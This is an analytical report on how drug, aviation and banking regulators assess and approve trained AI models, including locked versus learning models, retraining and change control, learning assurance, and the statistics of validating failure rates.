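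Each principle is only a sentence or two long and contains no number or procedure, so it would be hard to say that a company had failed one. The introduction reveals more about doctrine. It restates the existing test, under which regulators authorise drugs that have demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety and whose benefits outweigh their risks, and it states that the use of AI must reinforce those requirements.

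More detailed European texts are on the way. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, list a workshop on AI in clinical development in early 2027 and a consultation on AI in safety monitoring later that year. The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would have the EMA develop guidance on AI across a medicine's whole life, but would not create a separate approval for models.

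### Qualifying one tool for many drugs

Under the seven steps, each company justifies its own model for its own drug programme, which duplicates work if several companies want to use the same tool. The agencies can instead qualify a tool, which means accepting it for a stated context of use in any suitable programme. The FDA's draft directs companies to its qualification programmes for algorithms that evaluate patients, judge endpoints or analyse trial data.

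AIM-NASH, for example, helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of treatments for a severe form of fatty liver disease. Both the EMA and the FDA qualified it in 2025. The scores can decide whether a trial shows that a drug works. IntuitionLabs notes that pathologists remain responsible for the final interpretation. In the terms of the FDA's framework, this lowers the tool's influence, but the consequence of a wrong reading stays high. The pathologists' review lowers that influence only slightly if they nearly always accept the software's score.

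### Models in the factory

A model in a drug factory may run for years, so retraining and drift matter as much as they do for devices. In its draft, the FDA accepts that a manufacturing model may be "self-evolving", meaning it adapts without human intervention. The FDA asks manufacturers to monitor the model's performance continually, evaluate changes through their existing quality systems, and repeat parts of the credibility plan when a change is large enough. If a change affects the model's performance, the manufacturer should report it to the FDA under the ordinary rules for changes after approval. The FDA's drug centre also listed a separate guidance document on AI in manufacturing on its 2026 agenda (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*).

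European inspectors have proposed a much firmer limit in *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission published it for comment together with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for inspectors. It applies to critical uses of AI, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only static models, its term for locked ones, that always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and models that keep learning in use "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

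The draft excludes continuous learning but allows scheduled retraining. For example, a manufacturer could collect new images of vials, retrain its camera system offline and install the new version as another static model. Under the draft's change control clause, the manufacturer would have to document the change, evaluate whether the model needs retesting and fully justify any decision not to retest it.

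The draft sets strict requirements for the static models it does cover. Staff who have seen the test data should generally not help train the same model. The manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria before testing, and it may not set them below what the existing process already achieves. Drapeau (2026) points out in an opinion article, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace.

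Drapeau also contrasts the FDA, which asks whether a model is credible in one context, with the EU, which in its draft asks for something closer to conventional validation. For frozen models the contrast looks overstated, since both regulators ask for independent test data, suitable metrics and monitoring for drift. They differ on models that learn in use, which the FDA would have manufacturers monitor and the EU draft would keep out of critical work.

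Even a frozen model can fail when its surroundings change. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (November 2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that classified manufacturing incidents by risk. The client had trained it on data from a sterile production site, then also used it at a packaging site. There it rated every incident low or medium, including some that should have been rated high, because it relied on words such as "sterile" that the packaging staff did not use. Reviewers approved each rating, and the pattern emerged only when somebody compared several months of results by site. Nobody had changed the tool, but the packaging site was outside its context of use. The client now requires a formal assessment before using it at a new site.

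Annex 22 is not yet final. The consultation closed in October 2025 after drawing about 1,300 comments, and many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. The EMA then held a workshop in the summer of 2026, with questions that included how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how a manufacturer should validate one, according to its page *Good manufacturing practice*. The June minutes put publication in early 2027, and Bhandari's article in early November still called the text a consultation draft. The final version may well soften the exclusion, but the EMA has not committed to doing so.

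### Agreeing on changes in advance

Drug manufacturers often change their processes, for example by moving production to a new site or replacing a machine. A major change needs the FDA's approval first, while the company can report a minor one in its annual report. A company can also submit a comparability protocol, which describes a future change, the tests the company will run, and the results that would show the drug is still comparable to the drug made before the change. Once the FDA has approved the protocol, the company can usually make the change with a lighter form of reporting. The FDA's rules for biological products have provided for such protocols since 1997, long before Congress authorised change plans for devices.

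Q12 builds on the same idea. It is a guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and industry agree on technical standards, and the FDA issued it as guidance in 2021. Q12 lets a company identify "established conditions", the elements of a process that matter for quality and that the company cannot change without reporting to the regulator. In its draft on AI, the FDA suggests that companies use these tools for models. The manufacturer of the injectable drug could propose the camera system's minimum detection rate for underfilled vials as an established condition, but not the model's individual parameters. If the FDA agreed, the manufacturer could retrain the model without asking first, as long as the detection rate did not fall below that minimum.

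The device change plan closely resembles these arrangements, but a comparability protocol is meant to show that the drug has stayed the same, whereas a device maker usually files a plan to improve the device. This makes the drug version easier to police. The required fill volume of a vial does not change when the manufacturer retrains its camera system, so a shifting benchmark cannot mask a series of small losses. The manufacturer can also measure the vials directly, without relying on the model, but a hospital has no equally easy way to find out which collapsed lungs its classifier missed.

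### Has the doctrine for drugs changed?

The FDA still approves (a) a drug for the uses on its label. The closest it comes to approving software is qualification, in which the agency tells companies that it will accept a certain kind of evidence. Qualification does not put anything on the market.

A company that relies on a model now has to give the agency evidence (b) about the model as well as about the drug. But the draft does not change the "substantial evidence" test, which dates from the drug law of 1962. Regulators have long asked companies to show that a laboratory assay measures what it should, and a model that scores biopsies can go through much the same process.

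The burden of proof (c) stays with the company, which must show that its model is credible. But if the company keeps the credibility report on file for inspectors, the FDA may never read it, which makes the burden lighter in practice.

Existing rules also determine which changes need new approval (d). The FDA would handle a retrained factory model under its current reporting categories, with protocols that drug companies were using before anyone proposed them for AI. Annex 22 would restrict the models a factory may use for critical work, but it would not change the approval of the medicine. Of the four parts, the device and drug sides of the FDA differ most on this one, because planned changes were added to device law, while the drug side already had a procedure for them.

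## How do aviation authorities certify software that was trained?

Aviation authorities have difficulty certifying even a locked model, because training breaks the link between a requirement and the code that implements it. The failure rate they set is too low for any practical amount of testing to demonstrate, so they also have to examine how the developers built the software, and they rely on that link to do so.

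### From a requirement to a line of code

Most developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The FAA and EASA accept it as one way of showing that software is fit for a certified aircraft. For example, engineers building a cockpit warning that sounds when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up would write that behavior down as a requirement, divide it into more detailed requirements, and write code for each. A reviewer can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves.

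The engineers derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, a test or requirement is missing, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning has two conditions, so three tests are enough: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (no warning), and high with the gear up (no warning).

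How much a company must do to certify software depends on how much harm a failure could cause. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, and 26 for Level D, whose failure would have only a minor effect. Level E software, which has no bearing on safety, has none. All this work checks the program against its requirements, so it cannot make a bad requirement safe, as Boeing learned from the flight-control software on its 737 MAX.

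### Three billion hours

Regulators limit any failure that could destroy a large airliner to about one in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on old accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the resulting rate of one in ten million flight hours among them.

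Suppose a company wanted to show by testing alone that its software meets such a limit. If the software fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of running it for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, the company needs a failure-free run so long that software failing at rate p would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

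| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | DO-178C objectives | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major | C | 62 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

Three billion hours of testing would take about 342,000 years on one test rig, or 342 years on a thousand. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours. Fixing the fault would produce a new version, which strictly has no test record.

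Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers remove bugs, but they found that this also needs far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can still work if the other fails. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred is common to both, they will fail together about once in ten million hours, and no feasible experiment can rule that out. The same concern applies to two neural networks trained on the same images.

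Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure has only an even chance of seeing another t hours without one. They found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps, but not enough to reach one in a billion.

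So the authorities judge the development process as well as the tests, although nobody can convert DO-178C's 71 objectives into a failure rate, and the standard assigns no rate to a software level. Their confidence rests largely on decades of service in which software built this way has seldom caused a crash. That record is decent evidence for software built from requirements, but much weaker evidence for trained software, whose development process is new.

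Retraining makes this harder because the count of flight hours starts again with each new version. If a company installs a new version every six months, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day collects about 1.8 million hours on each one. Even if nothing goes wrong in that time, the company can only claim a failure rate below about 1.6 per million hours, which is some 1,600 times the catastrophic limit.

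### Why nobody can trace a weight

A landing aid might use a camera and a neural network to locate the runway, so that the pilot can check the aircraft's alignment. This example is invented, but EASA has worked through a similar system with a manufacturer. It is easy to write a requirement that the system find the runway's edges to within half a degree. The program is also short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers in loops, which an engineer can trace in the ordinary way. But the system's output for a given photograph depends on the network's weights, which make up most of its parameters and may number ten million.

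Developers could meet DO-178C's test coverage goals in an afternoon without learning whether the network mistakes motorways for runways, because one photograph of a runway runs nearly every line of the program. They also can't treat the weights as a settings file. DO-178C provides for such files, but engineers must be able to say what the right values are. Nobody can say what any given weight should be, because each one plays some part in processing almost every image.

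As early as 2021, SAE International's gap analysis *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* set out to explain why developers could not rely on the existing standards for AI. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that it may be difficult to describe a trained system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. EUROCAE's AI working group goes further, describing AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). That is misleading for a locked network, which normally gives the same answer to the same image. Chance enters during training, and the difficulty afterwards is that engineers cannot work out the answers in advance.

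### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's response is "learning assurance", a set of planned, documented steps to show that a trained model meets its requirements. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports that EASA developed the framework in a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss AI startup. EASA reasoned that if a model's behaviour comes from data, assurance should shift to the data and the learning process. It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on samples carries over to "unseen operational data" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021).

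The company starts by defining the system's **operating domain**, the conditions in which it will work. For the landing camera, these might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, paved runways between 30 and 60 metres wide, and a normal angle of approach. The company then defines a matching domain for the network, in terms such as image brightness and runway size in pixels. All the later steps depend on these limits, yet EASA gives developers no further guidance on setting them, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center. A company could make its evidence easier to collect by defining the domain narrowly, but the system might then switch itself off in light rain.

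**Data management.** The company collects images that cover the domain and records where each came from and who labelled it. It uses separate images for training, for choosing between candidate models and for the final test. Covering the domain is hard because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. If the company divides six conditions, such as light, haze and runway width, into five ranges each, there are 15,625 combinations, and 100 images of each would come to more than 1.5 million. With ten conditions there are nearly ten million combinations. The data can also look complete when it is missing a condition that nobody listed, such as low sun on wet tarmac.

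Engineers set the network's design, the measure of error that training will minimise and the rule for stopping, and they record their reasons. They also keep enough records for someone else to repeat the training. An auditor can check all of this, though the records are more like an experiment log than the design documents for ordinary code.

To verify generalisation, meaning that the network performs as well on new data as on its training data, the company might test it on 3,000 approaches to airports left out of the training set. If the network never fails, the 3/p rule gives a failure rate below one in 1,000 approaches. Each approach may yield thousands of video frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so counting them separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The engineers also check robustness, for instance whether dirt on the lens changes where the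 network locates the runway. EASA's research project on these methods, MLEAP, studied generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data.

**Implementation.** Engineers train the network on large computers, then convert it to run on a small processor in the aircraft, often with less precise numbers. The conversion can change some of its outputs, so they have to test the converted network again. The ordinary DO-178C steps still apply to the program that does the network's arithmetic.

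After installation, the company sets measurable indicators, looks for deviations and keeps records that an investigator could use. EASA said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a training-industry magazine article, that its current proposal does not allow learning during operation in certified environments. The company does any retraining on the ground and introduces the new model through a controlled, documented change.

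These steps do not solve the problem of the billion hours. If a system makes one approach an hour, one failure in 1,000 approaches is about a million times too many for a function whose failure could crash an aircraft. The company has to make up the difference by comparing the camera with radio or satellite navigation, or by letting the pilot make the final decision. EASA also plans to limit how critical the first AI systems may be, probably because less critical systems need much less testing. In the table above, a system whose failure would be "major" needs about 300,000 hours of failure-free running, which 100 rigs could complete in just over four months.

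### How much authority the system has

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems help a person gather information, analyse it or make decisions. Level 2 systems take some decisions or actions themselves while a person oversees them. Level 3 covers advanced automation, with little or no human intervention while the system is running. EASA divides each of these levels in two. People can override a Level 3A system but not a Level 3B one. Level 0 covers software that processes information without any link to a decision.

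The landing camera is at Level 1 as long as it only gives the pilot information to check. If the manufacturer connected it to the autopilot, it would move up a level or more, even if the network stayed the same. EASA also considers how severe a failure would be, as it does for conventional software.

A similar idea applies to AI tools that companies use on the ground. EASA told the conference that a tool may need no separate qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without checking it, the company should qualify the tool to match the risk. This is close to the FDA's notion of model influence in drug trials and has the same weakness. EASA acknowledges this when it warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

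Most of the systems that developers have to show still only assist people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes several of the ten finalists that EASA chose from 50 entries for a showcase in September. One helps crews compare options when something goes wrong, and its maker stresses that the pilot decides. Another analyses safety reports. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects to approve Level 3B only in 2050. These dates are forecasts about certification, so faster progress in AI would not by itself bring them forward.

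### The 2025 proposal and what it leaves out

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They are general specifications for trustworthy AI, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA wrote them to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The group that helped develop them included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

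The draft applies to Levels 1 and 2 and to models that learn from a fixed body of data. It covers supervised learning, in which the data include the right answers, such as photographs with the runway marked. It also covers unsupervised learning, in which the model finds patterns without such answers, which could suit a tool that searches engine readings for anything unusual. Unmanned Airspace reported when the consultation opened that EASA had postponed work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI.

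Draft guidance now covers some of the missing parts. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules and logic, and Level 3 systems. Comments were open until 12 August. Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into the framework because there may be no fixed set of labelled examples to audit. The system generates its own training data, usually in a simulator, so the simulator has to be representative too.

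EASA extended the comment period on the NPA from February to March 2026, and in September it was still preparing its responses, Ryan reports. It has promised a second notice that would connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) scheduled that consultation for 2026, but the notice had not appeared by 10 September and seems not to have appeared since. The project brief, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and frameworks to amend, including the one on design approval.

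EASA can adopt the general specifications by its own decision, which it plans to do in 2027, but the changes to aviation regulations also need an act of the European Commission. Until the Commission acts, an aircraft maker will have a detailed account of what EASA wants from a trained model but no binding AI rule in the regulation that governs its certificate.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to the direction of the proposal. It told Halldale that it would caution against rules that could be read as granting AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It wants aviation to certify AI "to the same standards as any other system", and considers black-box systems unsuitable. If "the same standards" means tracing every part of a system to a requirement, no neural network of useful size could pass. EASA says the level of safety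 must stay the same while the evidence for it changes. The pilots' doubt is reasonable, because nobody has yet shown in service that the new evidence is as good as the old.

### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA has taken a more gradual approach. It plans to start with lower-risk uses and apply what it learns to more critical ones. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing assurance methods, and applicants cannot use it to show compliance. The FAA calls a locked model "learned" AI and one that continues to change in operation "learning" AI. It can assess a learned system version by version, much as it assesses other software. A learning system would need continued assurance for as long as it flew, and the FAA has no established method for that.

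The roadmap also includes a principle against personifying AI: the FAA wants people to treat AI systems as tools, so that responsibility stays with those who design and use them. EASA describes Level 2 as "human-AI teaming", a term that invites more confusion about who is responsible for a mistake. In practice the difference may be small, because both agencies would start with fixed models that assist a crew.

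Both agencies are also waiting for the same standard. In 2019, SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. They released a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting that month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE has since moved this to 31 December 2026, and the working group still lists the document as a draft, with a meeting scheduled for 7 December. Supporting information and a study of the gaps on reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

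The delay matters because authorities rely heavily on industry to supply the detail, as they do with DO-178C. EASA can require a company to prove that its data are representative, but engineers also need agreement on what counts as proof. Without it, each company has to negotiate the standard of proof with the authority during certification.

### What has changed in the test for aircraft

Under these proposals, the authority would still approve an aircraft's design (a), with a trained model as one component. The applicant would still bear the burden of proof (c) and would also have to define the domain in which its model can be trusted.

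The rule on changes (d) also stays the same, and a retrained network counts as a change to the design. EASA lets approved design organisations classify changes and approve minor ones themselves, but a minor change must have no appreciable effect on matters such as reliability or how the aircraft operates. Retraining can alter a network's outputs anywhere in its domain, so a manufacturer would struggle to classify it as minor without repeating much of the verification. EASA appears not to have offered anything like the FDA's change plans for devices. It also bans learning in operation, which preserves the assumption that the aircraft flies with the design that was certified.

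The part of the doctrine that would change is the evidence (b). DO-178C rests on the idea that developers can justify every part of the software by a requirement, and learning assurance gives that up for the trained part. The applicant would instead show that it chose the data well, trained the model in a controlled way, and measured its performance on new data. This is a real change in what the authority accepts, at least for the less critical uses that EASA means to allow first, although one could call it absorption because the authority still judges process alongside tests and still demands more rigour where a failure would be worse. The old process allowed a reviewer to look for functions that nobody had asked for, while the new one offers only indirect evidence that there are none.

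It is not yet a general rule. Before 2027 at the earliest, EASA can apply these ideas only one project at a time.

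## How do bank supervisors oversee models that are retrained?

A bank can retrain its lending model every month without asking a regulator, while a device maker would need an authorised plan to do this. Supervisors approve only the models that some banks use to calculate regulatory capital. For other models, examiners review how the bank builds, checks and controls them, and object if it does this badly. US bank agencies narrowed the grounds for objecting twice in 2026.

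### The 2011 guidance

For fifteen years American examiners worked from SR 11-7, a supervisory letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. According to the cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve meant it for supervisors as well as banks, so it also served as a standard for assessing banks.

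The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can include expert judgement as long as the output is quantitative. This definition covers a neural network that scores loan applicants as easily as it covers older formulas, so the agencies could apply it to machine learning without rewriting it.

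The agencies wanted each model to face "effective challenge", which they said depends on incentives, competence and influence. They put little faith in criticism from a model's users, who are less likely to question results that favour them. For instance, a loan officer with a sales target will seldom complain that the model approves too many applicants.

Validation had three parts. Take an invented bank whose model predicts the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year:

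- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, the data and the choice of variables. They might change an applicant's income slightly and see whether the prediction jumps, which would suggest that the model is unstable.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks that the inputs are still accurate and compares the model with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's score. It also counts overrides. If loan officers often overrule the model and usually turn out to be right, the model needs work.
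- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the predictions with the defaults that followed, using a period that played no part in building the model.

The agencies also asked banks to review every model at least once a year, validate material changes, and log every change to the code. They asked banks that adjusted a model to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the old one. This routine made sense for models that changed occasionally.

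### What replaced it

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, SR 26-2. The two differ on several points that matter for a model that keeps changing.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Only "complex" ones, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules that rest on no statistical, economic or financial theory |
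| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| The harm to avoid | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Changed models | Validate material changes and test old and new side by side | Frequency and scope of changes help decide how much validation to do |
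| Use before validation | When scarce data or other limits prevent validation, with compensating controls | Also when the business need is urgent, with limits or closer monitoring |

Much of the older approach survives, including effective challenge and the three parts of validation. The agencies made one of those parts easier to apply to machine learning. In 2011 they wanted a model's theory to have support from published research and industry practice. They now accept that for some models it may be more practical to measure how the inputs affect the output, or to compare the model with others.

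Materiality has become more important. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define it by a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output affects business decisions. A bank that judges a model immaterial may need only to list it, monitor it, and watch for conditions that would make it material. That judgement can go out of date. A loan model that a bank retrains monthly may start on a $50 million pilot and, two years and 24 retrainings later, be deciding on billions of dollars.

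The guidance may still be relevant to banks below the $30 billion line if they use many complex models or do unusual business. The loss of the yearly review also matters a little less than it might seem, because a review under SR 11-7 could simply confirm earlier validation work. But the review did force someone to look at each model on a fixed date, which is useful for a model that drifts slowly.

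The agencies weakened the guidance most by changing the consequences of not following it. In 2011 they wrote that all banks should make their policies consistent with it. SR 26-2 rarely uses the word "should" and states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", with an exception for unlawful or unsafe practices in a footnote. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says instead that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism, which fits the footnote better.

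The legal change is small, since the agencies had acknowledged in their own regulations that guidance does not bind banks, but the practical change is larger. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). An examiner who finds a model that nobody has validated for three years now has fewer texts to cite and has to argue that the neglect is itself unsafe or unsound.

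### A higher bar for criticism

That argument became harder to make after 27 August 2026, when the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule defining an "unsafe or unsound practice". The agencies most often rely on this ground when they issue an order to a bank that has broken no specific law. Congress never defined the term. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the two agencies explain that some courts had relied on a 1966 statement by John Horne, then a federal savings bank regulator. Horne described conduct that was contrary to prudent operation and had abnormal risk, loss or damage as its "possible consequences".

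The new definition still requires the practice to be imprudent but replaces the other criteria. The practice must also be likely to materially harm the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, or it must already have materially harmed the bank. The definition took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

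The rule also covers the "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a milder and more routine tool that examiners use to tell a bank's management to fix a problem. The agencies had proposed to allow an MRA only if a practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, had already caused it, or broke a banking law. They adopted the rule with some modifications, and Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine 'Unsafe or Unsound Practices' and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the final standard as more stringent than before. Examiners can offer observations about practices below that threshold, but under the proposal the agencies could not treat these like MRAs. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to another law firm, Crowell & Moring (2026).

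Suppose the invented bank has $20 billion in capital and a $3 billion book of personal loans. Its model predicts that 4 per cent of borrowers will default in a year, and the true figure is 4.4 per cent. The unexpected defaults come to about $12 million a year, or 0.06 per cent of capital. An examiner would struggle to call that material harm, even if the bank had never validated the model. The definition lets the agencies consider several practices together, so an examiner would have a better case if the same neglect affected forty models, but someone would first have to find it in all forty.

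Opponents of the rule argued in their comments that it would keep examiners from catching problems early, and feared that banks would improve their results at the expense of controls. They also argued that weak policies and procedures can be a leading indicator of financial trouble. The agencies replied that these commenters had not demonstrated that link, and that the claim did not match supervisory experience. They added that examiners could still make observations and could act where a weak procedure met the new standard.

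Supporters of the rule also had a real grievance. One commenter said that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank staff were spending increasing time satisfying examiners. Another objected that heavy use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision. The American Action Forum (2026), a think tank that sees the rule as a check on examiner overreach, doubts that much will change unless supervisors' culture changes.

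For models, the opponents seem to have the stronger argument about timing. An examiner can spot a missing validation on the day they ask for it, while the losses from a bad credit model take a year or more to appear. The agencies are right that the commenters offered little proof, but outsiders cannot check the supervisory experience the agencies cite in reply.

### A model that changes faster than its review

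Suppose the bank retrains its loan model on the first of every month, and its validators need two months to review a version. Version 1 goes live on 1 January. The validators approve it on 1 March, but the bank replaced it with version 2 on 1 February. The same delay applies to every later version, so the bank is always using a model that its validators have not finished reviewing.

The bank could hold each version back until its review is complete. Two teams of validators, each starting on a new version every second month, would together finish one review a month. This would require twice the staff, and each version would be two months older when it entered use. That might be worthwhile for a very large loan book, so frequent retraining does not necessarily make ordinary validation impossible.

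Most of that work would be repetition, though. Suppose each version is trained on 24 monthly batches of loans, all old enough for the bank to know who defaulted within a year. Each retraining adds one batch and drops the oldest, so consecutive versions share 23 batches, and a monthly review would find little. But versions two years apart share none, so a bank that skipped the reviews would end up using a model trained on entirely different data from the one its validators last checked.

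The alternative is to validate the retraining procedure. The bank would first write down everything that stays fixed, including the source of the loans, the 24-month window, the permitted variables, the training algorithm and the tests. Only the parameters could change. Adding a variable, such as data from applicants' phones, would require ordinary validation.

The validators would then replay the procedure on old data. With ten years of loans and their outcomes, they could build the version the bank would have had in each past month, using only the data available at the time. A version can be trained only on loans at least a year old, so the first one needs three years of history. The other seven years yield 84 monthly versions. The validators would look hardest at the worst one, probably a version from the start of a recession that was trained entirely on good years. If the ten years include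 only one recession, the procedure has been tested on only one, however many versions the bank simulates.

Each month, the new version would go live only if it passed automatic checks. One check could run the same file of 10,000 past applicants through the old and new versions, so that any difference comes from the model and not from a change in who is applying. Suppose this check lets the average predicted default rate move by up to 0.1 percentage points a month. The rate could then fall from 4 per cent to 2.8 per cent in a year without failing a check, and the bank would be lending far too freely if the real risk had not fallen. The remedy, as with medical devices, is to also compare each version with a fixed reference. If the rate may differ by no more than 0.3 points from that of the last version validators fully reviewed, a fourth 0.1-point rise or fall in a row would bring them back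 in to work out whether borrowers' real risk had changed.

Repayment data come later but are more convincing. If the bank makes 5,000 loans with one version and expects 4 per cent to default, it expects 200 defaults, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 173 to 227. A true rate of 4.4 per cent would push the count above that range only about three times in ten. If the bank pools a year's loans from twelve versions, it expects 2,400 defaults out of 60,000, with a range of roughly 2,306 to 2,494. A true rate of 4.4 per cent would produce about 2,640, well above that range. The pooled loans are therefore a much better test of the retraining procedure than one month's loans are of a single version.

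Borrowers tend to default together when the economy weakens, so the real ranges are wider than these. The bank also has to wait until two years after the first of the twelve versions goes live for the full answer. The 2011 guidance suggested "early warning" measures for models with long horizons, and here the bank could track payments missed in the first three months.

Repayment data also leave out the people the bank turned down. If a new version starts to reject applicants from a certain trade, the bank will never learn whether they would have repaid, and later versions will train on very few loans to people in that trade. A bank can limit this problem by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, though some of them will default.

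Effective challenge would also have to work faster. Validators would need the authority to stop a release the same day and an older version ready to replace it. The whole arrangement resembles the change plan that the FDA authorises for a device, except that no regulator has to approve the bank's plan.

Neither American text describes this kind of validation. SR 26-2 could allow it, because the amount of validation may depend on how often a model changes. The exception for urgent business needs is a poor fit, since a bank cannot easily claim that an update it scheduled itself is urgent. Under SR 11-7, the bank would have had to decide whether a monthly update was a "material change", which the agencies had not defined for such cases.

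### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations for how banks manage model risk in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The accompanying *PS6/23* (2023) tells firms to manage the risk that a series of immaterial recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Some firms had objected that automatically rerunning tests after every recalibration would take too much computing, especially for trading and pricing models, so the PRA merged its separate clause on dynamic recalibration into a general one on model changes. It still expects firms to assess the combined changes over a "sufficiently long" period, according to KPMG (2023), but banks must decide for themselves how long that is.

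The PRA also defines a model more broadly than SR 11-7 did, to include systems with qualitative output, such as one that recommends products to customers. The American agencies have since narrowed their definition. But the British text covers fewer firms, only those with permission to use their own models for regulatory capital. The PRA expects other firms to manage model risk as they would any other risk.

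*Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will apply to all federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, a change to a model's parameters should prompt a review, as should drift or a significant change in the data. Read literally, that would mean a review after every retraining. When firms asked how to get internal approval for a model that is always changing, OSFI answered that they should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. It declined to give firms a grace period for validating updates to models they buy from vendors, but they may have an exceptions policy that allows limited use of a model before validation is complete.

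Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports that the oversight duties apply from October 2027 and the controls over a model's life cycle from October 2028. CNA (2026) reports that firms will also be accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them.

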